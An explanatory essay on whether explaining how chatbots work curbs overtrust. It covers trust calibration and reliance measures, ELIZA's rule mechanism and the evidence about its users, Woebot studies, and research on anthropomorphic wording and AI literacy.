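# Does knowing how a chatbot works stop people from trusting it too much?

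## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

Chatbots give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, and people sometimes accept them. One proposed safeguard is to tell users how the chatbot works, in the hope that they will neither mistake it for a mind nor take its answers on faith. Discussion of this idea usually starts with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a person typed and repeating the person's own phrases back. Its rules were simple and Weizenbaum published them, yet people are said to have credited the program with understanding even when they knew what it was. The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has is now called the ELIZA effect. Current chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs),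 neural networks that developers train to predict text and then tune to converse and carry out tasks. If knowledge failed to protect people from a program as simple as ELIZA, explanation looks like a poor safeguard for users of LLMs. Whether that inference holds depends on what "knowing how it works" and "trusting too much" mean.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. The distinction comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance only if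 circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still run the plant by hand because there is no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that motives such as saving time and reducing workload can lead people to use an answer whatever they think of its source.

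Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they need a record of which answers people accepted and which they rejected. The two measures agree only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed an AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Evidence that people report less trust in a chatbot after reading how it works therefore doesn't show that they would use it differently.

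Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also consider the resolution of trust, or how finely it tracks capability. Trust has poor resolution if someone feels much the same about a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Trust has specificity when it attaches to particular functions and situations rather than to the system as a whole. For example, a person might be right to trust a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but not to give the page number of a court decision. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to lawyers, arguing that they should check a tool's output in proportion to the tool's weakness at the task. Specificity matters for chatbots because people can ask them any kind of question, so a user whose trust is right on average can still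 trust a chatbot on tasks it does badly.

The corresponding failures of behaviour are overreliance, following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can measure them as the share of wrong answers that users accept and the share of right answers that users reject. Lee and See describe examples of both from long before LLMs. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought. Researchers pay less attention to underreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, describes it as potentially just as harmful.

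### Five things called transparency

A designer who promises "transparency" might be promising any of the following:

- to tell users that they are talking to a machine;
- to give a general account of how such systems work, for instance that an LLM builds its reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text;
- to open the code or, for a scripted chatbot like ELIZA, the hand-written rules from which all its replies come;
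- to explain one particular answer, by highlighting the words that weighed most in it, by stating reasons, or by showing the reasoning trace (the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers);
- to expose the internal states of a neural network, which are the raw material of interpretability research.

Telling users that a chatbot is a machine doesn't tell them how it works. General accounts, open code and exposed internal states are about how the system produces its output, so "mechanistic transparency" is a fair name for them. Explanations of single answers are harder to classify, because highlighted words may come from the computation itself, while a paragraph of reasons may misdescribe it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that an explanation can be wrong when the answer is right, or right when the answer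 is wrong.

Most of these distinctions hardly matter for ELIZA, because anyone who reads its script learns how the program works in general and can trace a given reply to the rule behind it. An LLM's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules, so a user who opens its files gets nothing like the understanding that ELIZA's script gives. A general account of how an LLM works is easy to give but explains little about any single answer. A result about one kind of transparency, or one kind of chatbot, therefore may not apply to another.

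Lee and See divide the same subject by what an operator can learn about a machine. Performance information covers what the machine does and how reliably, process information covers how it operates, and purpose information covers what its designers built it for. They recommend giving operators all three. Mechanistic transparency supplies process information, in the hope that people can use it to infer performance and work out where the machine will fail. A person with ELIZA's script can do this fairly well. People who learn that an LLM predicts text know that it can make fluent mistakes, but they would need much more information to identify which of its answers are wrong.

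A system can also be inspectable without a particular user having inspected it. Publishing ELIZA's rules allowed people to look at them, but didn't ensure that the person at the terminal knew them. Before concluding that knowledge failed to protect that person, one would want evidence that they had it. Experiments face the same problem, since participants can skip the explanation on the screen. Researchers therefore often include a manipulation check, which tests whether the experimental treatment registered with the participant. Schemmer and colleagues dropped one person out of 200 for failing theirs.

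Lee and See write that "availability of information alone will not ensure appropriate trust". They argue that people form trust through a mix of analysis, analogy with familiar categories, and feeling, and that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. If they are right, a user could read an accurate account of how a chatbot works, believe it, and still trust the chatbot about as much as before.

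### Crediting a mind and accepting an error

Mind attribution means crediting a system with understanding, intentions, feelings or other mental capacities. Mind attribution and overreliance can each occur without the other. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* didn't need to think their navigation system had intentions to follow it aground. A person might feel that a chatbot is kind and good company, and still look up every drug dose it mentions. The two are easy to confuse because the ELIZA story suggests both: people thought the program understood them, so presumably they also believed what it told them.

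Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish between attributing experience to a chatbot, such as emotion and consciousness, and attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, attributions of mental states in their preregistered experiment predicted trust in an LLM's advice differently from judgments of its intelligence alone. It is therefore risky to use people's belief in a chatbot's inner life as a measure of their willingness to take its advice.

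The two errors may still be causally linked. Lee and See warned in 2004 that giving a machine speech to make it a conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to it, form false expectations of what it can do, and trust it inappropriately. They offered this as a conjecture about design and recommended evaluating such features carefully. If they were right, an explanation that stopped people from attributing human characteristics to a chatbot might also remove some of the overreliance. It might equally convince a user that the chatbot feels nothing without making them any better at spotting bad tax advice.

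### Why lowering trust is not calibrating it

For questions with two possible answers, simple arithmetic connects reliance to results. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $u$ the underreliance rate and $o$ the overreliance rate. The user ends up right either by following a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so

$$\text{user accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o).$$

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out in detail what follows from this way of counting. Suppose four people use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time ($a = 0.8$).

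| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows most answers, indiscriminately | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| The same user, made warier | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Tells right answers from wrong ones, mostly | 95% | 30% | 90% |

If a warning makes someone follow 70% of a chatbot's answers instead of 90%, but gives them no better idea of which to follow, their accuracy falls by twelve points, because most of the answers they newly reject were right. In general, when users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, each point of change in how often they follow the system changes their accuracy by $2a - 1$ points, where $a$ is the share of the system's answers that are right. Here $a$ is 0.8, so the change is 0.6 points. Being warier of every answer raises accuracy only when the system is wrong more often than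 right.

The user who scores 90% still follows 82% of the chatbot's answers. Someone who followed 82% of them at random would score about 69%, and the difference comes entirely from which answers each user rejects. With $a = 0.8$, a user does better than accepting everything only if the share of wrong answers they catch is more than four times the share of right answers they reject. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, that ratio must exceed nineteen, and rejecting answers indiscriminately lowers the user's score more.

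Real participants can behave much like the indiscriminate users in the table. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw static explanations followed 86% of its recommendations and were right 61.5% of the time. If they had chosen at random which 86% to follow, they would have been right between 62% and 63% of the time.

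Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. The warning in the table looks like a success if researchers measure only overreliance, because acceptance of wrong answers falls from 90% to 70%.

The formula is a simplification. When a question has two options, a user who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one, but a user who rejects a chatbot's wrong date still has to find the correct date. The formula therefore overstates how well sceptical users do on open questions. It also counts all mistakes as equal. If accepting a wrong answer could injure someone and rejecting a right one only means a few minutes of checking, being warier in general may be worth some loss of accuracy. That would be a reason to want less reliance, but it would not make the user's trust calibrated.

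The two rates also cannot distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement. Suppose someone never looks at the chatbot and is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, their answers will match 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and a researcher would see selective reliance where there was none. To avoid this, Schemmer and colleagues record the user's answer before and after the advice appears, and look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the advice. When the first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the user keeps the first answer. The person who ignores the chatbot scores zero on the first measure and 100% on the second, which correctly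 shows no reliance on it. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review take this approach.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and some participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a borderline significant difference ($p = 0.05$). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.87% to 69.45%. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. If the result holds up, highlighting reduced underreliance but had no detectable effect on overreliance.

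Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks of asking people for a first answer. People may anchor on what they said first, and many decisions outside the laboratory involve no independent first judgment. The second drawback applies especially to chatbots, since people often turn to one because they have no answer of their own.

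## What users of ELIZA and later scripted chatbots did

The stories about ELIZA are evidence about how readily people attribute a mind to a machine and confide in it. They can't show overreliance, because ELIZA didn't offer advice that a user could accept or reject. Judging them requires some idea of what the program did and what its users knew about it.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a system in two parts. One is a general engine for cutting up and rearranging sentences. The other is a script, a file of keywords and rules that the engine applies. The famous conversations come from a script named DOCTOR, which makes the program respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, one who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. When a user types a sentence, the program works through these steps:

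1. It scans the words from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranked one controls the reply. The program also cuts the text at commas and full stops, so that it only ever works on one phrase.
2. During the scan it swaps pronouns: "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you", "you" becomes "I".
3. It tries the keyword's decomposition rules in order until one fits. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits the phrase into numbered parts.
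4. It applies a reassembly rule, a template that combines some of those parts with stock words. Each pattern has several templates, and the program cycles through them to avoid repeating itself.
5. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or brings back something from earlier in the conversation.

In Weizenbaum's published dialogue, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords, finds none before the comma, and deletes "Well". It then finds the keyword "my", which it replaces with "your", and changes "me" to "you". The first decomposition rule for "my" requires a family word, such as "mother" or "wife", somewhere after "your". It fails because "boyfriend" is not on the family list. The second rule is `(0 YOUR 0)`, in which each zero stands for any number of words. This rule matches and splits the phrase into an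 empty first part, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". Its first reply template, `(YOUR 3)`, prints "your" followed by the third part, so ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here".

This reads like a therapist drawing out a reluctant patient, but the same rule would have turned "My bicycle needs a new chain" into "Your bicycle needs a new chain". The program also swaps pronouns without applying any grammar. It changes "You are very helpful" to "I are very helpful", but the user never sees the mistake because the matching template discards "I are" and puts "What makes you think I am" before "very helpful".

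In the dialogue's last and most impressive exchange, the user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do "with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program built this reply from a stored sentence, though a reader may feel that the therapist has seen a connection. Whenever "my" controls a reply, the program also stores a reworded copy of the user's sentence, and it can print the oldest copy when a later input contains no keyword. Shrager (2021) explains in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that a counter runs repeatedly from one to four, and a stored sentence comes out only when the counter is at four. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum himself told readers that all the other replies in the dialogue respond only to the line just before them, and that any further continuity they had noticed was an illusion.

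Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from its role as a therapist. If a patient tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The DOCTOR script also ranks "computer" and its near-synonyms above every other keyword, and the first reply attached to them is "Do computers worry you". Weizenbaum wrote that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding.

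### What a user could have known

The 1966 paper printed the DOCTOR script in full and described the engine in detail, but did not include the engine's source code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the Massachusetts company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote his own version from the description without seeing the original. In 2021, Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues then transcribed it, wrote replacements for a few missing functions and got it running in December 2024 on an emulated 1960s computer, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). With the script from the 1966 paper, the program reproduced the published dialogue except in two places, where the recovered version lacks features that the paper describes.

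The missing code matters less here than the dates, because a patient reader could work out most replies by hand from the script and the description. *Inventing ELIZA*, a 2026 book by Ciston, Berry and colleagues, presents the recovered system as far more sophisticated than earlier documentation suggested, so "simple" is a relative term. An archive copy of one conversation is dated 22 March 1965, ten months before the paper appeared, so participants in the earliest sessions had no published explanation to read.

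People at the terminal had another way to inspect the rules. Lane and colleagues found that typing a plus sign switched the recovered program from conversation to a teaching mode. There the user could display the rule behind any keyword, rewrite it, and return to the conversation to see the effect. The 1966 paper mentions this only in passing, and a user who hadn't heard of the command would have been unlikely to find it by accident.

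Many later accounts of "ELIZA" concern other programs. Cosell's version spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a short BASIC imitation, which a magazine printed in 1977, spread among owners of home computers. The sociologist Hans Pruijt looked for a version to use in teaching and found that the publicly available ones in suitable languages did not come close to Weizenbaum's specification (*Social Interaction with Computers*, 2006). An anecdote about how people reacted to ELIZA may therefore be about a cruder program with the same name.

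### What Weizenbaum reported in 1966 and 1967

The 1966 paper has one sentence about users' beliefs, in which Weizenbaum writes that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He doesn't say how many there were, describe them, or record what anyone had told them beforehand. Their mistake also differs from the one in the usual story. These subjects thought a person was replying, so they had every reason to expect understanding. "Hard to convince" does imply that somebody struggled to correct them. That would be a failure of the most basic kind of transparency, telling people that they are talking to a machine. It doesn't show whether seeing the program's rules would have changed their minds.

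Weizenbaum describes the secretary a year later, in his 1967 paper. He writes that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. He adds, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

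Weizenbaum's secretary may have asked him to leave the room because she felt ELIZA understood her. She may also have been embarrassed to type about herself while her employer watched, or curious to see how the program would respond to something she wouldn't say in front of him. A person writing in a diary may want privacy too, without supposing that the diary understands. Weizenbaum doesn't report asking her why she wanted him to leave. He also doesn't report what she typed, how long she stayed, or whether she thought afterwards that the program had understood any of it.

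Her knowledge of the program is just as uncertain. Weizenbaum says she knew ELIZA was a machine, but he does not claim that she knew how it worked, and watching somebody write a program over many weeks wouldn't necessarily have taught her about its decomposition rules. Her story is therefore weak evidence that people who understand how a chatbot works still trust it too much.

In the same paper, Weizenbaum says he told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were actually talking to one, and under no circumstances to step out of the role. Retellings usually leave this out. He adds that the program's replies deteriorated remarkably quickly when people did step out of the role. Transcripts from such sessions are hard to use as evidence of belief, because a subject who confided in the machine as if it were a doctor was doing what the experimenter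 had asked. Some users may have started by pretending and ended up feeling that something understood them, but their transcripts would look much the same as those of users who were only pretending.

Weizenbaum thought the illusion could break. In both papers he argues that people make generous assumptions about a conversational partner and explain away odd replies for as long as they can. When the excuses become too many or contradict each other, users may abandon their whole image of the partner and conclude that it is not so clever after all. In this account, experiencing the program's failures ends the illusion, and an explanation of its rules plays no part.

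### The dialogue and its versions

The published conversation is an uncertain record. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of the group that studies the ELIZA archive, compared the surviving versions. In the March 1965 copy, the user hopes to get along with "father", and no mother appears. In a version from later that year, she says she needs some help, "that much is clear", and by 1966 this has become "that much seems certain". The text is stable after that. Weizenbaum edited a number of the archived transcripts by hand, and Berry and Ciston think he probably drew on several conversations to make the famous one. Shrager thinks he almost certainly either constructed it for the paper or heavily cleaned up a real conversation.

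Lane and colleagues ran the program and showed that, given the user's lines, it could produce nearly all of its side of the conversation. This cannot establish that one person typed those lines in one sitting, or meant them.

Later writers have often merged the "young lady" of the dialogue with the secretary. This makes the story more dramatic, because it gives the woman who wanted privacy an unhappy love life and a father who is afraid of everybody. Berry and Ciston think these writers merged the two by accident, but leave open whether they were the same person. One informant, who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s, told their group that the secretary was the original "young lady". The group also discussed whether either woman was a composite or an invention. Berry and Ciston conclude that the secretary did use the system, and in August 2024 they added that they were now highly certain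 they knew her name.

### How the claim grew by 1976

Weizenbaum, by then a critic of his own field, returned to the secretary in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in passages that Berry and Ciston reproduce. He writes that she had watched him "for many months and therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program". The 1967 paper stated as fact that she knew this, whereas the book infers it from her having been there. Her request comes "after only a few interchanges", much as before. The main change is in how he uses the anecdote. It illustrated a technical success in 1967, but in 1976 it supports the claim that people became deeply involved with the program and "unequivocally" anthropomorphized it, and soon afterwards the much stronger claim that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

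Later writers have added to Weizenbaum's 1967 account of his secretary using ELIZA. In Pruijt's summary, Weizenbaum witnessed her confiding sensitive personal problems to the program, but in his own account he learned only that she wanted him to leave. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* says she "insisted" that he leave, whereas in the 1967 account she asked whether he would mind leaving.

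The central claim, that people kept believing the program understood them even after an explanation of how it worked, appears in the 1976 book but in neither of the 1960s papers. In a later chapter, Weizenbaum writes that people would often ask to talk to the system in private, and would afterwards "insist, in spite of my explanations, that the machine really understood them". This is first-hand testimony from the person best placed to give it, so it should carry some weight, but it is a general recollection from about a decade after the events. He names nobody, gives no numbers, and does not describe the explanations. They could have been anything from "It only looks for keywords" to an hour spent going through the script, and these might have had very different effects.

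In a less often quoted part of the same passage, Weizenbaum writes that the illusion was strongest, and that people clung to it most tenaciously, among those who knew little or nothing about computers. If he is right, knowledge did make a difference, even if a few words from the inventor were not enough. The pattern could also have other causes, since people who knew about computers in the 1960s were mostly programmers and engineers, who may have differed from other users in their willingness to confide in anything. Still, Weizenbaum's observation fits poorly with later writers' use of ELIZA as proof that understanding the machine is no protection.

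The introduction to the book supports the same conclusion. In it, Weizenbaum complains about the exaggerated powers that even a well-educated audience will attribute to "a technology it does not understand". He was responding to the widespread belief that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. He blamed ignorance for that belief, so he was not arguing that knowledge would be useless.

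### Other witnesses

Pruijt remarks in a footnote that the information in the literature about ELIZA's impact on users is anecdotal. The surviving anecdotes also conflict on how people reacted.

In the typescript *A Turing Test Passed*, Daniel Bobrow, a researcher at BBN, describes a company vice president who came into the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. A note on the teletype gave instructions to type messages there and end them with a period. The vice president knew nothing about the program and thought he was typing to Bobrow. Pruijt knew this story in versions without names and found it hard to believe because so much in it depends on coincidence, but Bobrow's account at least has an identifiable witness. In the versions Pruijt summarises, the user becomes furious at the answers and never discovers that he is talking to a program. In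 this, the clearest case of someone mistaking ELIZA for a human being, the user was irritated and showed no sign of attachment or trust.

Experts in therapy also reacted in different ways. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge who were "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for clinical use. They knew it was a program. Their mistake, if it was one, was to expect too much of it as a treatment, a form of overtrust that doesn't depend on believing the machine has a mind. A copy also ran at the System Development Corporation in California, where the programmer Jeff Barnett looked after two visiting psychology professors from UCLA. In a note that Shrager reproduces, Barnett recalled that they laughed and kept calling the program perfect, by which they meant perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

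These people may have been more or less typical than the secretary. The anecdotes can't show which, because people preserved the ones they found striking.

### The experiments at Massachusetts General Hospital

Better evidence could have come from Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, who worked in a psychiatric research laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital and began publishing experiments with ELIZA in 1967. In an ordinary conversation, both people adapt to each other, so it is difficult to tell who caused what. According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), ELIZA attracted them because a program with fixed rules keeps one side of the conversation steady, and researchers can then vary its behaviour and study how the person responds. The three researchers used Weizenbaum's own program with a slightly different script, named YapYap.

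Printouts of their subjects' conversations survive in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reports that he worked with the group in 1967 and 1968. The YapYap script also survives, and researchers who ran it again reproduced the machine's replies exactly. Shrager knows of no other authentic conversations between ordinary people and the original ELIZA. Berry and Ciston print an extract from one of the group's 1967 papers in which a subject mentions being very depressed and the program prompts the subject to say more about these feelings. The subject answers that they usually start on going to work, and the program prompts for a little elaboration.

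This is a much better record of what people typed to a known set of rules than an anecdote would be. It shows that at least some subjects answered the machine's questions seriously and at reasonable length. However, the words on a printout are consistent with almost any belief about where the questions came from. A subject who thought a doctor was typing and one who had read the script could both have written that they felt depressed at work.

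The hospital researchers were interested in communication and seem to have regarded the question of machine intelligence as a nuisance. In a passage Shrager quotes, they complain that the program's plausible conversation often leads to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer" and may distract from its usefulness in research. This suggests that people who saw the program at work disagreed about its intelligence, and that the illusion was far from universal.

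### Woebot

The ELIZA record lacks numbers, but some exist for Woebot, a later scripted chatbot. The psychologist Alison Darcy and her company launched Woebot in 2017, and it led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. People wrote its lines in advance, and software chose among them based on the user's replies. Woebot presented itself as a robot, so its users, like Weizenbaum's secretary, knew they were dealing with a machine.

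Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) tested the chatbot Woebot on 70 people aged 18 to 28. They randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and directed the other 36 to an e-book about depression in college students. The Woebot group used it about 12 times on average. Symptoms of depression fell significantly in that group but not in the other. The trial was small and short, and participants knew which treatment they had received, but it suggests that knowing the therapist was software did not stop people from using it or getting some benefit.

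Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, studied attachment more directly, using questionnaires from 36,070 people who had started using Woebot only days before. The questionnaire was a standard measure of the alliance between patient and therapist, and its section on their bond covers such things as whether the patient feels liked, respected and cared about. Woebot's average bond score was 3.8 on a scale from one to five, which the researchers judged comparable to published scores for human therapists.

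This is far more evidence than one request to leave a room, and it supports the part of the ELIZA story about users' feelings. Many people reported something like a relationship with a program that had told them what it was. There are reasons to discount the figure somewhat. People who disliked Woebot probably stopped using it before they reached the questionnaire. The comparison with human therapists used scores from other studies with other patients. Darcy ran the company that sold Woebot. The questions were also worded for a partner who can like and respect someone, so a user who agreed that Woebot respected them may have meant only that the program was polite.

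Even at face value, the score does not show that users were making a mistake. A person can feel supported by lines they know a psychologist wrote in advance, just as a reader can by a book. Neither study measured overreliance, because neither tested whether people with a strong bond were more likely to follow Woebot when its advice was wrong. The researchers also did not test whether explaining how the software chose its lines changed users' scores.

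The company shut the app down on 30 June 2025. Darcy cited the cost and difficulty of getting clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, while newer LLM chatbots were developing faster than the agency's rules for them.

### The comparison that Weizenbaum proposed

Testing how an explanation affected ELIZA's users would have required at least two groups, only one of which learned how the program worked before talking to it. Weizenbaum came close to designing such an experiment. In his 1966 paper, he suggests studies in which subjects believe that a human is typing, and asks what part the initial instructions play. He also asks what subjects would come to believe about the machine from talking to it if the experimenter told them it was a machine. A third group could have first read the DOCTOR script or spent half an hour changing the rules in the teaching mode. According to Shrager,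 Weizenbaum outlined a paper on experiments of this general kind but never got past the draft stage, and he never used ELIZA for such research himself.

Without that comparison, the record supports only modest claims. At least one person who knew that ELIZA was a machine wanted to use it in private. Many of Woebot's users, who also knew it was a machine, reported a bond with it. If Weizenbaum remembered correctly, some people, mostly those who knew little about computers, still believed that ELIZA understood them after he had explained how it worked. These accounts don't show what share of users reacted in these ways, or how much larger that share would have been if the users had known less. Explanation might have worked on nine people in ten and still left Weizenbaum with the same stories, because the people it worked on would have given him little to write about.

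## The case that explaining the mechanism removes the illusion

Weizenbaum expected that explaining how a program works would stop people from seeing it as intelligent. His 1966 paper on ELIZA opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away", which he thought was truest of computer programming. He writes that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", leaving a collection of procedures that are each easy to understand. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curio rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum says he wrote the paper to change people's view of ELIZA in this way, and that few programs needed it more.

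Bilofsky (1981) warns buyers of a home-computer version of ELIZA about the same effect in its manual, *ELIZA Conversation Writing Language with DOCTOR "Psychiatrist" Script*. He tells them that they will marvel at ELIZA's cleverness while it remains a mystery, but may feel it is "just a gimmick" once they know its secrets. He advises them to play with it as much as they like before reading on, because afterwards they may find it less fun, "or at least, a different kind of fun". A seller gains little by calling his own product a gimmick, so he had probably noticed the effect in himself or others. But the warning could also serve to intrigue buyers, and he doesn't report how any of them reacted.

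Something similar seems to happen to whole branches of AI. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed in her book *Machines Who Think* that once a program solves a problem, people stop counting the solution as evidence of intelligence. This pattern is now called the AI effect. For example, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had used brute force rather than understanding.

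The AI effect is weaker support for Weizenbaum than it looks. Most people who are unimpressed by a chess program have never learned how it searches for moves, so they may have lost their wonder through familiarity rather than explanation. Chess players also still defer to programs they regard as mere computation, and they are right to, because the programs play better than they do.

### The argument in steps

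The reasoning behind Weizenbaum's opening goes roughly as follows:

1. A program gives replies that its user can't account for.
2. The user fills this gap with the explanation that works for other people, namely that whoever is replying understands.
3. A description of the mechanism accounts for the same replies without any understanding.
4. The user no longer needs a mind to explain the replies, and so attributes less of one to the program.

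Weizenbaum writes that ELIZA's users credit their conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, but that all of this is their own contribution to the conversation. The philosopher Paez uses the term "robot mindreading" for the general habit of attributing mental states to AI systems in order to explain and predict what they do.

An example in the 1966 paper shows how the third step is supposed to work. A foreigner who knows little English hears someone say "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem sympathetic, he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He has repeated the rest of the sentence by ear, and would have done the same with any other ending. Readers who follow the example can see that ELIZA doesn't need to know what "unhappy" means either.

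The four steps end at mind attribution, so the argument still has to connect mind attribution to trust and reliance. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson include a mental model of the system in their description of calibrated trust, but this doesn't show that explaining the mechanism produces calibrated trust. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed the research on how transparency affects trust and found the relationship complex.

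If the argument is right, an explanation should remove the illusion to the extent that it accounts for what impressed the user. ELIZA's script explains every reply the program gives, but a general account of how an LLM works does not explain every reply from the LLM. A user who has just watched an LLM fix a broken program will still wonder how predicting text could do that, and could still conclude that the LLM understands the code. The argument is therefore strongest for scripted chatbots, and applying it to LLMs requires evidence that a partial explanation is enough.

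### Plainer words for AI

Two groups make this case today. One group, advocates of AI literacy, wants to teach people how the technology works. AI for Education's *Lower Student AI Literacy Predicts Higher Propensity to Use AI on Assignments* warns that users who don't properly understand AI may overestimate or misinterpret what it can do. The other group wants people to stop describing AI in human terms. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes, because such language may hide important limitations. Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* recommends breaking a system's actions down into the algorithms and sensors behind them, partly to help non-specialists understand what the system can and can't do.

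Bender and Inie had already helped to test whether the wording matters. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) gave two short descriptions of each of 16 invented products, including a legal adviser, a delivery vehicle and a language tutor. One description used human-like terms and the other avoided them. For example, an email assistant named Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described each way, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust or the one they thought would give better output.

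Overall, human-like wording made almost no difference to which product people trusted. When people chose which product they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, which is consistent with chance. For personal assistants and recommendation systems, they picked it about 56% of the time. People who said they knew more about computers did not respond differently from the rest.

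Some participants also misread the plain versions. One who had seen Cameron described as pattern matching said they would trust it with personal data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal adviser because it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only changed "neural networks" to "weighted networks". For these people, the more accurate wording hid that the product was AI and so made it seem more trustworthy.

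This result is evidence against the idea that changing a few words will reduce trust, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of explaining the mechanism. The phrase "automatic pattern matching" names a mechanism without explaining how it works. Inie and colleagues also measured only stated trust in products that didn't exist, so they couldn't observe reliance. They did not ask whether people attributed minds to the products.

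### Knowledge and the sense of magic

People who know more about AI seem to find it less wondrous. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a comparison of 27 countries and six studies of individuals, with between 234 and 1,099 participants each. In the six studies, people took a multiple-choice test about AI and reported how much they used it, how willing they were to use it, or whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do certain tasks. In general, the people who knew less were keener on AI, although most people whom the researchers polled beforehand had expected the opposite.

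One study of 1,006 people, representative of the US population, tested whether seeing AI as magical helps explain why people who scored higher on the 25-question test had a weaker preference for AI over a human. Participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Each additional correct answer went with a drop of 0.09 points, on a seven-point scale, in how magical AI seemed, and a drop of 0.10 points in preference for AI. The sense of magic statistically accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of the drop in preference, which is only a modest part of it.

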